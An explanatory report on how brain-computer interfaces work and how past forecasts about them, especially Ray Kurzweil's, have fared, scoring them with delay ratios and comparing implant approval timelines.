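# The track record of forecasts about brain-computer interfaces and cognitive enhancement

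## Brain-computer interfaces, cognitive enhancement and how a forecast is scored

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands or text, or stimulates the brain to deliver information. Engineers design most BCIs for people with paralysis. The first long-term implant in a person dates from 1998, according to *Motor Cortex Coverage Predicts Signal Strength of a Stentrode Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface*. Cognitive enhancement is the broader aim of raising healthy people's memory, attention or reasoning above their usual level through drugs, training, embryo selection or implants.

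For decades, inventors, companies, governments and researchers have made dated forecasts about brain-computer interfaces and cognitive enhancement. Some have also predicted when people will merge with AI, meaning that a person and an AI system are joined so closely that they think or act as one. Some of these forecasters see the merger as a way to keep AI safe. Many of the dates have now passed, so anyone can check the forecasts. Checking them fairly requires some knowledge of what the devices do and the same rules for every forecaster.

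### From a firing neuron to a word on a screen

A neuron fires by producing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which a nearby electrode detects as a change in voltage. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the full process of turning these signals into text for one man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He was paralysed, and strangers could not understand his speech. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the strip of cortex that controls the muscles of speech. For each electrode, software counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold and measures the signal's power in the frequency range where spikes occur. These two measurements produce 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.

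*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) covers the same man's surgery and first eight months. It reports that each electrode picks up a single neuron or a small number of them. The number of channels therefore does not give the number of neurons.

To interpret the 512 numbers, a decoder, which is a program that maps neural activity to intended output, first has to learn from examples. A sentence appears on a screen, the man tries to say it aloud, and the software pairs his neural activity with the sounds he was attempting. The decoder therefore learns to recognize attempted speech, not to read thoughts. On the first day, after half an hour of training, it had a word error rate of 0.44% with a 50-word vocabulary. Word error rate is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted as a share of the words intended. On the second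 day, the team added 1.4 hours of training data and enlarged the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and the error rate was 9.8%. By the fifteenth session, it was 2.5%.

Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder estimates which of the 39 sounds of American English the man is attempting, if any. Language models then assemble the most likely words. Some of the accuracy comes from these models, which exploit the regularity of English, so clean text doesn't prove that the electrodes picked up every sound he attempted.

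The man also uses the same electrodes to move a cursor. He imagines moving his right hand, and a second decoder turns the brain activity into speed and direction. A third detects an imagined hand gesture and treats it as a click. To calibrate the cursor, he tries to steer towards targets in known positions so that the software can match his brain activity to the intended direction. With the later of two cursor decoders, he gained control in under a minute on an average day. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. However, his carers still spent about 20 minutes a day connecting cables to sockets fixed to his skull, and the computers fill a wheeled cart.

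Researchers usually compare a cursor with a keyboard or a voice by information transfer rate, measured in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a user is equally likely to want any of eight keys, three yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining options, will always identify the right one, so each choice carries three bits. A user who picks one key a second without mistakes sends three bits per second. Mistakes lower the rate, and its formulas account for them. Predictability also reduces the information sent. In English, for example, a "u" after a "q" carries almost none.

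### Where the electrodes sit

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, so it needs no surgery. Chetty, Bennett and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring motor intent for BCI control* that EEG requires a cap, conductive gel and a fresh setup each day, and that the electrodes sit 14 to 20 millimetres from the cortex, with the skull in between weakening and smearing the signal. *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact* gives the resolution of EEG as about 10 millimetres in space and 50 milliseconds in time, much longer than a neuron's spike, which lasts about a millisecond.

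Doctors can implant the Stentrode, made by Synchron, through a blood vessel without opening the skull. The device is a self-expanding metal mesh tube, 8 by 40 millimetres, with 16 electrodes. Doctors pass it up through the jugular vein and open it in the large vein that runs along the top of the brain, next to the motor cortex, according to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*. The tube's centre then lies about 6 millimetres from the cortex on average.

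Chetty and colleagues recorded simultaneously from a Stentrode and an EEG cap while one man with ALS moved his ankles. The Stentrode generally gave the stronger response per channel, though only in some frequency bands and conditions. The team discarded 4.75% of trials because of interference in the EEG, mostly from muscles, and 0.25% because of interference in the Stentrode, which was more prone to picking up the heartbeat. Neither method distinguished left-ankle from right-ankle movement to a statistically significant degree. The study is early evidence of a modest advantage over scalp EEG, but it had one participant and nine usable channels, and several of its authors worked for Synchron.

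Surface arrays lie on the brain or, in some designs, outside the dura, the tough membrane around it. Surgeons must open the skull to place them, and they record the combined activity of many neurons. For intracortical implants, surgeons must open the dura as well and insert electrodes into the cortex. In the 2023 operation, the surgeons cut an opening 5 centimetres square and drove the electrodes 1.5 millimetres into the cortex with a pneumatic inserter. The operation took five hours, and the man went home on the third day.

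Placing electrodes deeper makes it possible to record single spikes. Two earlier speech systems that Card and colleagues cite give a rough idea of how much this helps. Each had about 17 hours of training data. The system with a surface array got 25.5% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, while the intracortical system got 23.8% wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000. The comparison is loose because different people used the systems, but the intracortical system's vocabulary was more than a hundred times larger.

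However, *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* lists the risks of infection and tissue damage, and the need for frequent recalibration, among the drawbacks of intracortical arrays. Signals can also fade over months, though they did not fade much in the man with ALS. After 19 months, more than 90% of the electrodes on each array still detected spikes, and the speech decoder mostly recalibrated itself in the background. Whether other people's implants will last as well is unknown.

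### Reading and writing, restoring and enhancing

Brain-computer interfaces can write to the brain as well as read from it, by passing small currents through electrodes to make neurons fire. Reading and writing have advanced separately. Speech implants only read; according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, they give the user no feedback by stimulation.

One use of writing to the brain is to supply a sense of touch. Current delivered to the cortical area that handles touch can produce a sensation at a particular spot on a paralysed hand. Conveying what an object feels like is much harder. *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the fact that researchers only partly understand how the brain processes touch, there are very many possible stimulation patterns, and the hardware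 cannot reproduce natural neural responses.

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (2026) summarises a long-term study of brain stimulation that produces touch sensations. Five participants, followed for two to ten years, received more than 170 million pulses. On 53 occasions a sensation outlasted the stimulation, once for nine and a half minutes, but none of these sensations was painful. The current a participant needed in order to feel anything rose slowly each year. The sessions were short and supervised, and they do not establish a safe dose for continuous use or for other parts of the brain. Forecasts that implants will deliver knowledge or skills also depend on writing information into the brain, but they require far more than the touch sensations these five people felt, or the visual ones that other studies produce by stimulating the visual cortex.

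The other distinction is between restoring a lost ability and improving a healthy one. The 2021 guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, defines implanted BCIs as devices that restore lost movement or sensation to patients with paralysis or amputation. The distinction matters because regulators expect the potential benefit to the patient to outweigh the potential harm before a trial can start. The man with ALS communicated at six or seven words a minute before his operation and averaged 56 afterwards, a gain well worth five hours of surgery. The same implant would give a healthy person a slower way to communicate than ordinary speech.

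Companies do not always distinguish between restoring abilities and enhancing them. Paradromics, which makes an intracortical implant, says it develops interfaces to "restore and enhance human capabilities". Its current study is about restoration and tests whether the device can turn intended speech into digital communication.

### From first patient to approval

The first-in-human implant is the first time a device goes into a person. It often happens in an early feasibility study, a small trial of whether the device is safe and works well enough to develop further. A larger feasibility study may follow, and then a pivotal trial, whose results are meant to support an application to sell the device. The FDA regards implanted BCIs as significant-risk devices, so each of these studies needs its permission in the United States. Approval to sell the device is a separate decision. For the highest-risk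 class of device, FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* page describes the approval process as the agency's most stringent, and a maker may not sell the device before completing it.

Headlines blur these stages. In *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman reported in November 2026 that the FDA had cleared Neuralink to begin what the company calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. More than 30 people had taken part in its earlier work. In its announcement, the company used "FDA approval" to mean approval to run the trial, and the implant remains experimental.

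China has gone further. Its regulator registered Neuracle's NEO, which helps people with impaired hands to grasp, on 13 March 2026, and a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant on 13 July, according to Liu Qiyu's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026). Chu, in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*, calls NEO the first invasive BCI cleared for clinical use anywhere. It is invasive only in a broad sense, since its electrodes rest outside the dura and do not touch the brain.

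### Scoring a forecast

A statement counts as a forecast if it has an event, a date, and a test that would give an enthusiast and a sceptic the same result. For example, "By the end of 2015 a regulator will have approved an implant that lets a paralysed person type" counts, but "Implants will change how we communicate" does not, because it lacks a date and such a test. If a forecast gives only a year, its deadline is 31 December of that year. If it gives a range, such as "eight to ten years", its deadline is the end of the range.

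Most of the difficulty in scoring a forecast comes from deciding what counts as fulfilling it. NEO would fulfill a forecast of an approved implanted BCI by the end of 2026, but not one of FDA approval or of approval for electrodes inside the cortex. Accuracy is just as ambiguous. When the man with ALS read prompted sentences, the best decoder got 99.2% of words right. By his own strict rating, 53.3% of sentences were entirely correct without editing over the whole period of his own conversation at home. A forecast of "accurate" typing by thought could pass on the first figure and fail on the second. Where a forecast's wording allows two readings, both are scored.

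A plain verdict of right or wrong treats a forecast that came true a month late like one that is decades adrift. The delay ratio is finer. It is the time the event actually took divided by the time the forecast allowed for it, both counted from the day of the forecast. Take an invented inventor who speaks in December 2010:

| Forecast date | What happened | Verdict in December 2026 | Delay ratio |
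|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Event in December 2014 | Correct | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |
| December 2015 | Event in December 2025 | Late | 15 ÷ 5 = 3 |
| December 2015 | No event yet | Overdue | At least 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2 |
| December 2035 | No event yet | Open | None |

The overdue forecast's ratio is only a lower bound because the event has not happened yet. If it happens in 2030, the ratio will be 4, and if it never happens, there will be no final ratio. Leaving such forecasts out of an average would make forecasters look more accurate than they were, because it would remove the worst misses. Treating 3.2 as final would have the same effect to a lesser degree. The median is often unaffected. For example, if the ratios are 1, 1.5, 2, "at least 3" and "at least 4", the median is 2 however long the last two events take.

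A one-year delay doubles the time taken on a one-year forecast but adds only about 3% to a thirty-year one, so the score should include both the ratio and the delay in years.

An open forecast has not failed, because its deadline has not arrived. But a forecast for 2035 can come true today and cannot fail until 2036, so a tally that includes early successes and ignores pending forecasts will look too good. A fair hit rate uses only forecasts whose dates have passed. Sceptical forecasts are scored the same way as optimistic ones. If someone said in 2010 that an event would take until 2030, and it happened in 2020, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 0.5 and the forecast was wrong by ten years.

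A scoring rule cannot correct for a biased sample of forecasts. Reporters print bold promises, and people remember them. A researcher who told a conference in 2005 that little would reach patients for thirty years made no headlines, and that forecast is hard to find now. Founders are also a selected group, because few people start an implant company believing it will take forty years. A list of famous promises will therefore lean towards optimism and overstate the typical delay for forecasts in general. Scoring every dated claim in a book, or every answer to a survey, removes part of the bias.

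Not every dated statement is a sincere forecast, one that gives the speaker's real expectation. A funding agency may set a four-year goal that it expects most of its teams to miss, because a hard target gets better work from them. A founder raising money benefits from giving an early date, whether or not they believe it. Sincerity can't be observed directly, so it has to be judged from the wording ("we expect" or "we aim to") and the occasion, which are on record. Goals and fundraising statements still get an outcome and a delay ratio, but they don't count towards any measure of how well people predict, because a missed date may reflect ambition or salesmanship rather than an error of judgement.

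## Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of computers inside the brain

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built reading machines for the blind and now works at Google, has been forecasting when computers will be inside the brain since the 1990s. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil expected that by about 2030 computers would feed information into the brain along direct neural pathways, and implants that improve memory and reasoning would be coming onto the market. He went further in a March 1999 interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, saying that by 2029 it would be possible to scan a person's brain, record every detail that matters to its processing and re-create it in a computer. He expected this to be routine by 2040.

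*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that around 2030, nanorobots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries would create virtual reality from inside the nervous system. Kurzweil also dated the Singularity to about 2045. He defines it as the point at which people merge with AI and expand their intelligence beyond anything they can now comprehend.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept that date and gave forecasts for the years before it. He predicted that simple brain-computer interfaces would affect daily life much as smartphones do "during the coming decade". He expected that in the 2030s people would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, to computers in the cloud. AI would then extend people rather than compete with them, an idea that others have turned into a proposal for AI safety.

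| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Result in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking machines let paraplegic people walk and climb stairs | 1999 | 2009 | Correct or late, depending on the reading |
| Cochlear implants are in wide use | 1999 | 2019 | Correct |
| Retinal implants exist, but few blind people have them | 1999 | 2019 | Correct |
| Paraplegic people routinely walk with nerve stimulation and exoskeletons | 1999 | 2019 | Overdue, delay ratio at least 1.3 |
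| Images written onto the retina give full-immersion virtual reality | 2005 | 2010 | Overdue, delay ratio at least 3.7 |
| A scan captures every relevant detail of a brain | 1999 | 2029 | Open |
| Researchers simulate a whole human brain | 2010 | About 2029 | Open |
| Direct neural pathways feed information to the brain | 1999 | About 2030 | Open |
| Nanorobots create virtual reality inside the brain | 2005 | About 2030 | Open |
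| Simple interfaces affect daily life as smartphones do | 2024 | 2034 | Open |
| People connect the neocortex to the cloud | 2024 | 2039 | Open |
| Detailed brain scanning is routine | 1999 | 2040 | Open |
| People extend their minds many millions of times over | 2024 | 2045 | Open |

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked his forecast of walking machines for paraplegics correct. His main evidence was the iBot, a wheelchair that climbs stairs, but its user doesn't walk. He also cited HAL, a Japanese robotic suit that detects faint signals on the skin when the wearer tries to move. HAL needs some nerve signals to reach the muscles, so the forecast is correct only if "paraplegic" includes people with partial paralysis. He also named the eLEGS exoskeleton, but its maker unveiled it in October 2010, ten months after the deadline. If that was the first device to qualify, the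 delay ratio is about 1.1.

The two correct forecasts for 2019 were modest. Surgeons were already fitting cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, when the book came out. Kurzweil correctly expected retinal implants to reach only a small share of blind people.

None of the five forecasts that have come due involves putting a device into a healthy brain, so Kurzweil has no track record on that subject yet. Any confidence in his dates has to rest on his method or his record on other technologies.

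### From cheaper computing to better brains

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of an information technology to design the next, so price and capacity improve exponentially. When one design reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, another replaces it and the improvement continues. The trend has held up well for computing. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, which is a doubling about every sixteen months.

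Kurzweil extends the curve to biology, arguing that medicine has become an information technology now that scientists can read the genome, and will improve in the same way. In 2010, he wrote that the cost of reading each unit of DNA had halved every year since 1990, and that the resolution of brain scans and the amount of data on the brain were doubling every year. He expected a full simulation of the human brain around 2029.

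These curves measure the cost of collecting and processing data, while the forecasts are about what doctors will be able to do to a living person. Data costs can fall much faster than medicine improves. The cost of sequencing a genome has fallen by a factor of more than 30,000 since 2005, but health has not improved nearly as much.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001, for example, that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Dan Luu, who compared the records of well-known futurists in 2022, found that Kurzweil had assumed it was already rising by almost half a year per year. The actual figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and growth since 1950 had been roughly linear or slowing. By 2016, Kurzweil had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

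Kurzweil applies his law to information technologies, which he says can outgrow any one design because storing or transmitting a bit takes almost no material, but not to products such as razors. A brain implant is partly each kind of product. Its decoder is software, which improves with more data and computing power. Its electrodes have to reach living tissue without doing much harm, surgeons have to implant them, and regulators want to know how patients fare over months or years. Faster computers can shorten the design work but not a twelve-month follow-up. Even the number of neurons that researchers can record at once has grown far more slowly than computing power.

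Kurzweil supports his case with implants that already exist, including some that partly replace the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form memories. These devices require long, invasive surgery. *We Are the Borg*, in The American Scholar, points out that he avoids this problem by proposing a "noninvasive" method that nobody has invented yet. A growth curve cannot predict when such a method will be invented, because there is no data to plot.

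### Accuracy scores from 7% to 86%

Kurzweil's record on technology in general is easier to measure, but the scores vary widely. He graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and called 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning he expected them to come true within a couple of years. Those 127 make up 86% of the total. He marked 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

To get independent ratings for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI and forecasting, had nine volunteers rate 172 statements about 2009 from the same book. The scale ran from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". A separate group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, rated the same statements more harshly. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own accuracy.

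Armstrong repeated the exercise in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), with 105 statements about 2019. The 34 assessors made 3,078 judgements, more than half of them a flat "false". In his instructions, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he asked them to judge the world in 2019 and to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was. Kurzweil therefore got no credit for remote teaching, which became the norm a year later because of the pandemic.

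The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the 86% figure in an article that cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded the list as it stood when the article came out and found 7% of the predictions accurate.

| Judge | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 about 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
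| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105 about 2019 | About a quarter | About two-thirds |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Not given |

Leniency about dates explains little of the gap. If the 12 "essentially correct" statements had been counted as wrong, Kurzweil would still have scored 78%. Differences in how each judge read the wording explain much more. Kurzweil marked his forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as correct because people wore iPods on their blouses and some jackets had pockets for gadgets. He had also said that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen by including the printer on a desk, and expected to pass it soon by counting each core of a processor as a computer.

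In "Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism" (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2010), John Rennie argued that loose readings make many of Kurzweil's forecasts almost impossible to falsify. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie observed that if the spread of smartphones and other small devices counts as disappearance, computers had already disappeared when Kurzweil made the forecast.

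The lists of predictions also differ. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 from his book in an early reply to critics, and 147 from the same book in October 2010. Splitting a sentence into separate predictions can change the score. Armstrong's volunteers assessed one statement that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel and another that local roads were still mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a failed forecast scored 50%. Luu used yet another list, so the 7% does not rate the same 147 statements as the 86%.

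Armstrong's results deserve the most weight, because he used many judges and none of them was grading their own work. Even so, his two groups differed by 12 percentage points on the same statements about 2009. No one has a good baseline for comparison either. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku a hit rate of 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil is not unusual among futurists. A high hit rate can also come from taking few risks, as with the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100% mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones.

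### Software and bodies

For brain implants, which forecasts failed matters more than the average. In the 2019 exercise, five statements got the worst possible score from everyone who rated them, and all five were about making a virtual world feel real. In these statements, which Armstrong lists, Kurzweil expected phone calls with three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eye, and a simulated sense of touch that was widely available and "fully convincing". People would use it for medical examinations and sex, and would often prefer it to the real thing. These forecasts required engineers only to fool the senses from outside the body, while the nanorobots he expected about a decade later would have to do so from inside the brain.

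Good ratings did not always reflect technological foresight. The best-rated statement in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, with a mean of 1.3, was that a human underclass would still be an issue. An unusual number of answers were "cannot decide" for the statement that by 2019 scientists would fully recognize that the brain has many specialized regions, each with its own pattern of connections. Neuroscientists already knew this in 1999.

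Kurzweil did better on software. He expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, and they were. He also expected computers to run on circuits of carbon nanotubes, but silicon remained standard. In a 2020 comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a reader who had graded the earlier forecasts wrote that Kurzweil tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology. The same reader noted that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good enough only in the last few years before the deadline. This is one person's impression, not a score, but the unanimous failures are consistent with it, and a brain link that enhances thinking needs both new hardware and new biology.

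### Kurzweil's defence

Kurzweil replies that his critics pick out a few misses and ignore the rest, and that he specified his predictions by decade, not by year. He also questions how much a near miss counts against a forecast. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. In a film Kurzweil made, an AI fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would then win the money, but Kurzweil takes Kapor's real view to be that such a machine is centuries away, if it is possible at all, and on that question Kurzweil would have been right.

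Kurzweil has a point, since a machine that passed the Turing test in 2033 would give his 1999 forecast a delay ratio of only about 1.1. He also forecast in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Armstrong suspects that most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 would have been much worse than Kurzweil's, and credits him for writing down and dating his predictions.

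The defence is weaker on timing, which Kurzweil says is the purpose of his method. He began studying trends because most inventions fail by coming too early or too late, and he uses the law to schedule his own projects. IEEE Spectrum noted that a company could have been in trouble if it had relied on his forecasts to launch products for self-driving cars or live speech translation in the 2000s.

### Subsense and the forecasts for the 2030s

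The forecasts for 2029 and 2030 have three or four years left, and nobody yet sells an implant that improves memory or reasoning in healthy people. The 2034 forecast is technically easier to meet, but it requires very fast adoption. NEO was first implanted commercially in July 2026, so interfaces would have to spread from a few patients to much of the population in eight years. Devices worn outside the head would make that easier, and Kurzweil's wording allows them.

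In September 2026, Kurzweil joined Subsense, a four-year-old firm in Palo Alto, to advise on products and vision (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, much like an allergy spray. Magnetic coils in a cap would then control the particles in the brain to stimulate neurons or read their activity. At the announcement, Kurzweil said, "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain."

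Subsense has raised $27 million and is still at the preclinical stage, with some experiments on mice. The cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. The company hopes to offer a medical product first and a consumer one later. For Subsense's technology to fulfill the forecast for the 2030s, the company would have to complete every stage of human testing and approval by the end of 2039 and also connect the neocortex to the cloud, which is far harder than stimulating or reading some neurons. Kurzweil now has a professional interest in the outcome, so any date he gives for Subsense's product is a company target rather than an independent forecast.

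## How long implants take from first patient to approved product

Any implant that fulfills Kurzweil's forecasts for the 2030s will first have to pass clinical trials, and earlier implants give some idea of how long that takes. Cyberkinetics, a Massachusetts company that the Brown University neuroscientist John Donoghue co-founded in 2001, began testing an intracortical implant called BrainGate in June 2004 in a man with a spinal cord injury. The implant had 100 electrodes and a connector that passed through the skin. Within about 20 sessions, the man could play simple computer games and operate a television by imagining movements.

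In October 2004, Cyberkinetics told American investors in its *Form 8-K* that it anticipated "an initial market launch in approximately 3-5 years". That range ended in October 2009. BrainGate has never gone on sale, so the forecast is overdue, with a delay ratio of at least 4.4.

The filing announced the merger that took Cyberkinetics public, so the company had a reason to give an early date. It planned to follow five patients for a year, run further trials and then consider applying for a humanitarian device exemption. The exemption is for devices that serve small groups of patients, and the maker has to show that the device is safe and probably beneficial, but not fully prove that it works. A later version with no connector through the skin would go through full premarket approval.

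Cyberkinetics ran out of money before BrainGate became an approved product. Its share price began to fall in 2006, and it could not raise the funds it needed, according to *Researchers and Entrepreneurs Move to Revive BrainGate* (Pope, 2010). In 2008, it sold the business that made its electrodes and recording equipment for $982,000 and used most of the cash to pay down a loan. It kept the patents on clinical uses of BrainGate but announced that its priority was now Andara, a device meant to repair nerves after a spinal injury. By August 2008, it was pulling out of the BrainGate trial, according to *Cyberkinetics Loses Energy* (Roush, 2009). The FDA had still not approved Andara when the company shut down in 2009. The BrainGate patents sold for less than $1 million in April of that year.

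Donoghue had left the board in October 2008 to continue the research with public and charitable money. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) covers all 14 people who received the implant in these trials from 2004 to 2021, four of whom had joined the original trial. The hardware barely changed, apart from a second electrode array for each new participant from 2013 and a wireless transmitter from 2017. The researchers were finding out what an implant could do, and for most of that time no company was taking BrainGate towards approval. The long wait for a product therefore reflects a lack of commercial backing as well as technical difficulty.

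### Four implants that reached the market

Other implants that stimulate the nervous system have gone from first patient to approved product in the United States, starting with cochlear implants. William House and John Doyle implanted one in Los Angeles in 1961 (*A Five-Decade Text Mining Analysis of Cochlear Implant Research*), and the FDA approved a model for adults in 1984 (*New Criteria of Indication and Selection of Patients to Cochlear Implant*).

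Deep brain stimulation sends current through electrodes far below the cortex to control symptoms such as tremor. *Comparison of Globus Pallidus Interna and Subthalamic Nucleus in Deep Brain Stimulation* dates the first implanted stimulator for tremor to 1980. *Neurosurgical management of non-spastic movement disorders* dates the first FDA approval to 1997.

The other two are more recent. NeuroPace's RNS System sits in the skull, detects abnormal activity that may lead to a seizure and stimulates the brain to stop it. The Argus II, made by Second Sight, gave some blind people crude vision by sending images from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes on the retina.

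| Device | First human implant | Start of the trial behind the approval | US approval | Years from first implant | Years from start of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | 1961 | Uncertain | 1984 | 23 | Uncertain |
| Deep brain stimulation for tremor | 1980 | Uncertain | 1997 | 17 | Uncertain |
| Argus retinal implant | 2002 | 2007 | 2013 | 11 | 6 |
| NeuroPace RNS System | About 2004 | 2005 | 2013 | About 9 | 8 |

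The median time from first implant to approval is 14 years, but this figure depends on which patient counts as the first. The 1980 tremor patient had multiple sclerosis, and the first reported case in Parkinson's disease followed in 1987. The 2002 retinal implant was an earlier model with 16 electrodes, while the Argus II had 60 and entered its main trial in 2007. Counting from 1987 and 2007 instead would lower the median to 9.5 years.

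Even the higher figure leaves out implants that never reached the market. Adding BrainGate, still unapproved after 22 years, raises the median to 17. But regulation cannot explain all of the cochlear implant's 23 years, because Congress did not give the FDA power to require approval of new medical devices until 1976.

NeuroPace's dates show most clearly where the time went. Its pivotal trial took almost four years, and the analysis, application and review took another four. The trial began in December 2005, enrolled 240 people and finished collecting data on its main outcome in October 2009, according to BiotechHunter's *RNS® System Pivotal Study*. NeuroPace applied for approval in 2010. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) dates its expert panel's recommendation to February 2013 and the approval to that November.

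The Argus II, a retinal implant made by Second Sight, shows that a company can stop supporting an implant after it is approved. The FDA approved the Argus II under the same humanitarian exemption that Cyberkinetics had hoped to use, and about 350 people received one of Second Sight's retinal implants. The company stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that users could no longer count on the company for repairs or replacement parts. If the external processor broke, a user could lose the artificial vision while the electrodes stayed in the eye. Someone who receives a brain implant at 30 could need support for 50 years, longer than most medical device start-ups last.

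### NEO's short route to approval

NEO, the first implanted BCI approved for sale anywhere, took much less time than any of these. Surgeons in Beijing first implanted it in October 2023, and China's regulator approved it in March 2026, less than two and a half years later.

The approved use is narrow. Paradromics' *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S* describes the eligible patients as adults aged 18 to 60 with a spinal cord injury in the neck who still have some upper-arm movement but cannot fully grasp. Eight electrodes pick up signals from the motor cortex, and an air-powered glove closes the hand.

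According to Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026), the evidence came from 36 people, four in a feasibility study and 32 in a larger trial that Huashan Hospital in Shanghai ran with 11 other institutions. Paradromics notes that no serious adverse events related to the device were reported in the trial. Huashan's president told a conference that 81.3% of participants had significantly better use of their arms and hands a year after surgery, even without the glove, according to Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*. That percentage matches 26 of the 32 people in the larger trial.

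Intensive practice may explain some of the improvement in hand function. Fudan University describes one participant who trained for at least six hours a day. He received his implant in November 2024, only 16 months before the regulator approved the device. Paradromics gives the trial's follow-up as 18 months, but not every participant can have been followed that long by the time of approval.

Trials of this size also happen outside China, and the main Argus II trial had 30 participants. But the FDA approved the Argus II under an exemption with a lower standard of evidence, and NeuroPace's trial was several times larger. NEO also sits outside the dura, which avoids some of the risk of intracortical implants. NEO's fast progress is good evidence that a simple device with a specific medical use can reach patients quickly, but weaker evidence about how long a device with hundreds of electrodes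 inside the cortex would take.

Neuracle's short-term forecast was correct. In March 2026, the company expected the first patient outside a trial to receive NEO that year, according to China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026). The first such patient received it in July, and surgeons had completed 14 commercial implants by 5 December. The first recipient told Yicai Global that he could now pick up objects and pour water, but wanted lighter equipment and finer control of his fingers.

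### Where the other companies stand

No implanted BCI has FDA approval for long-term use. In June 2026, Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* described the most advanced companies as moving from early feasibility studies to pivotal trials. Neuralink got permission for its pivotal trial that November.

| Device | First human implant | Years since | Stage in December 2026 |
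|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate | 2004 | 22 | Academic feasibility study |
| Stentrode (Synchron) | 2019 | 7 | Early feasibility study |
| Layer 7 (Precision Neuroscience) | 2023 | 3 | Cleared in the US for short-term use |
| NEO (Neuracle) | 2023 | 3 | Approved in China |
| Connexus (Paradromics) | 2025 | 1 | Early feasibility study |

Synchron has completed a one-year study of six people in the United States. It raised $200 million in November 2025 and has since started a second early feasibility study, according to its competitor Paradromics. Seven years have passed since Synchron's first patient, less than the median time the older devices took to reach approval, but Synchron still has a pivotal trial and an FDA review ahead.

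Precision has come closest to an American product. In April 2025, the FDA cleared the company's Layer 7, a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that lies on the surface of the brain, for use of up to 30 days. Clearance is easier to get than approval, because the maker only has to show that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Surgeons can use Layer 7 to map brain activity around the time of an operation, but a paralysed person cannot take it home to control a computer.

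Cyberkinetics followed the same strategy two decades earlier. It developed NeuroPort, a version of its electrodes for monitoring patients for up to 30 days, which the FDA also cleared. Medical Device Daily reported that the company hoped NeuroPort would make neurosurgeons more willing to accept BrainGate as a long-term implant. A short-term clearance can bring in revenue and experience, but this one did not lead to a long-term product.

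Paradromics is at an earlier stage. It briefly tested its Connexus implant during a patient's epilepsy surgery in 2025 and began long-term implants in 2026. That September, it announced that its first participant, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, had used the device to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone.

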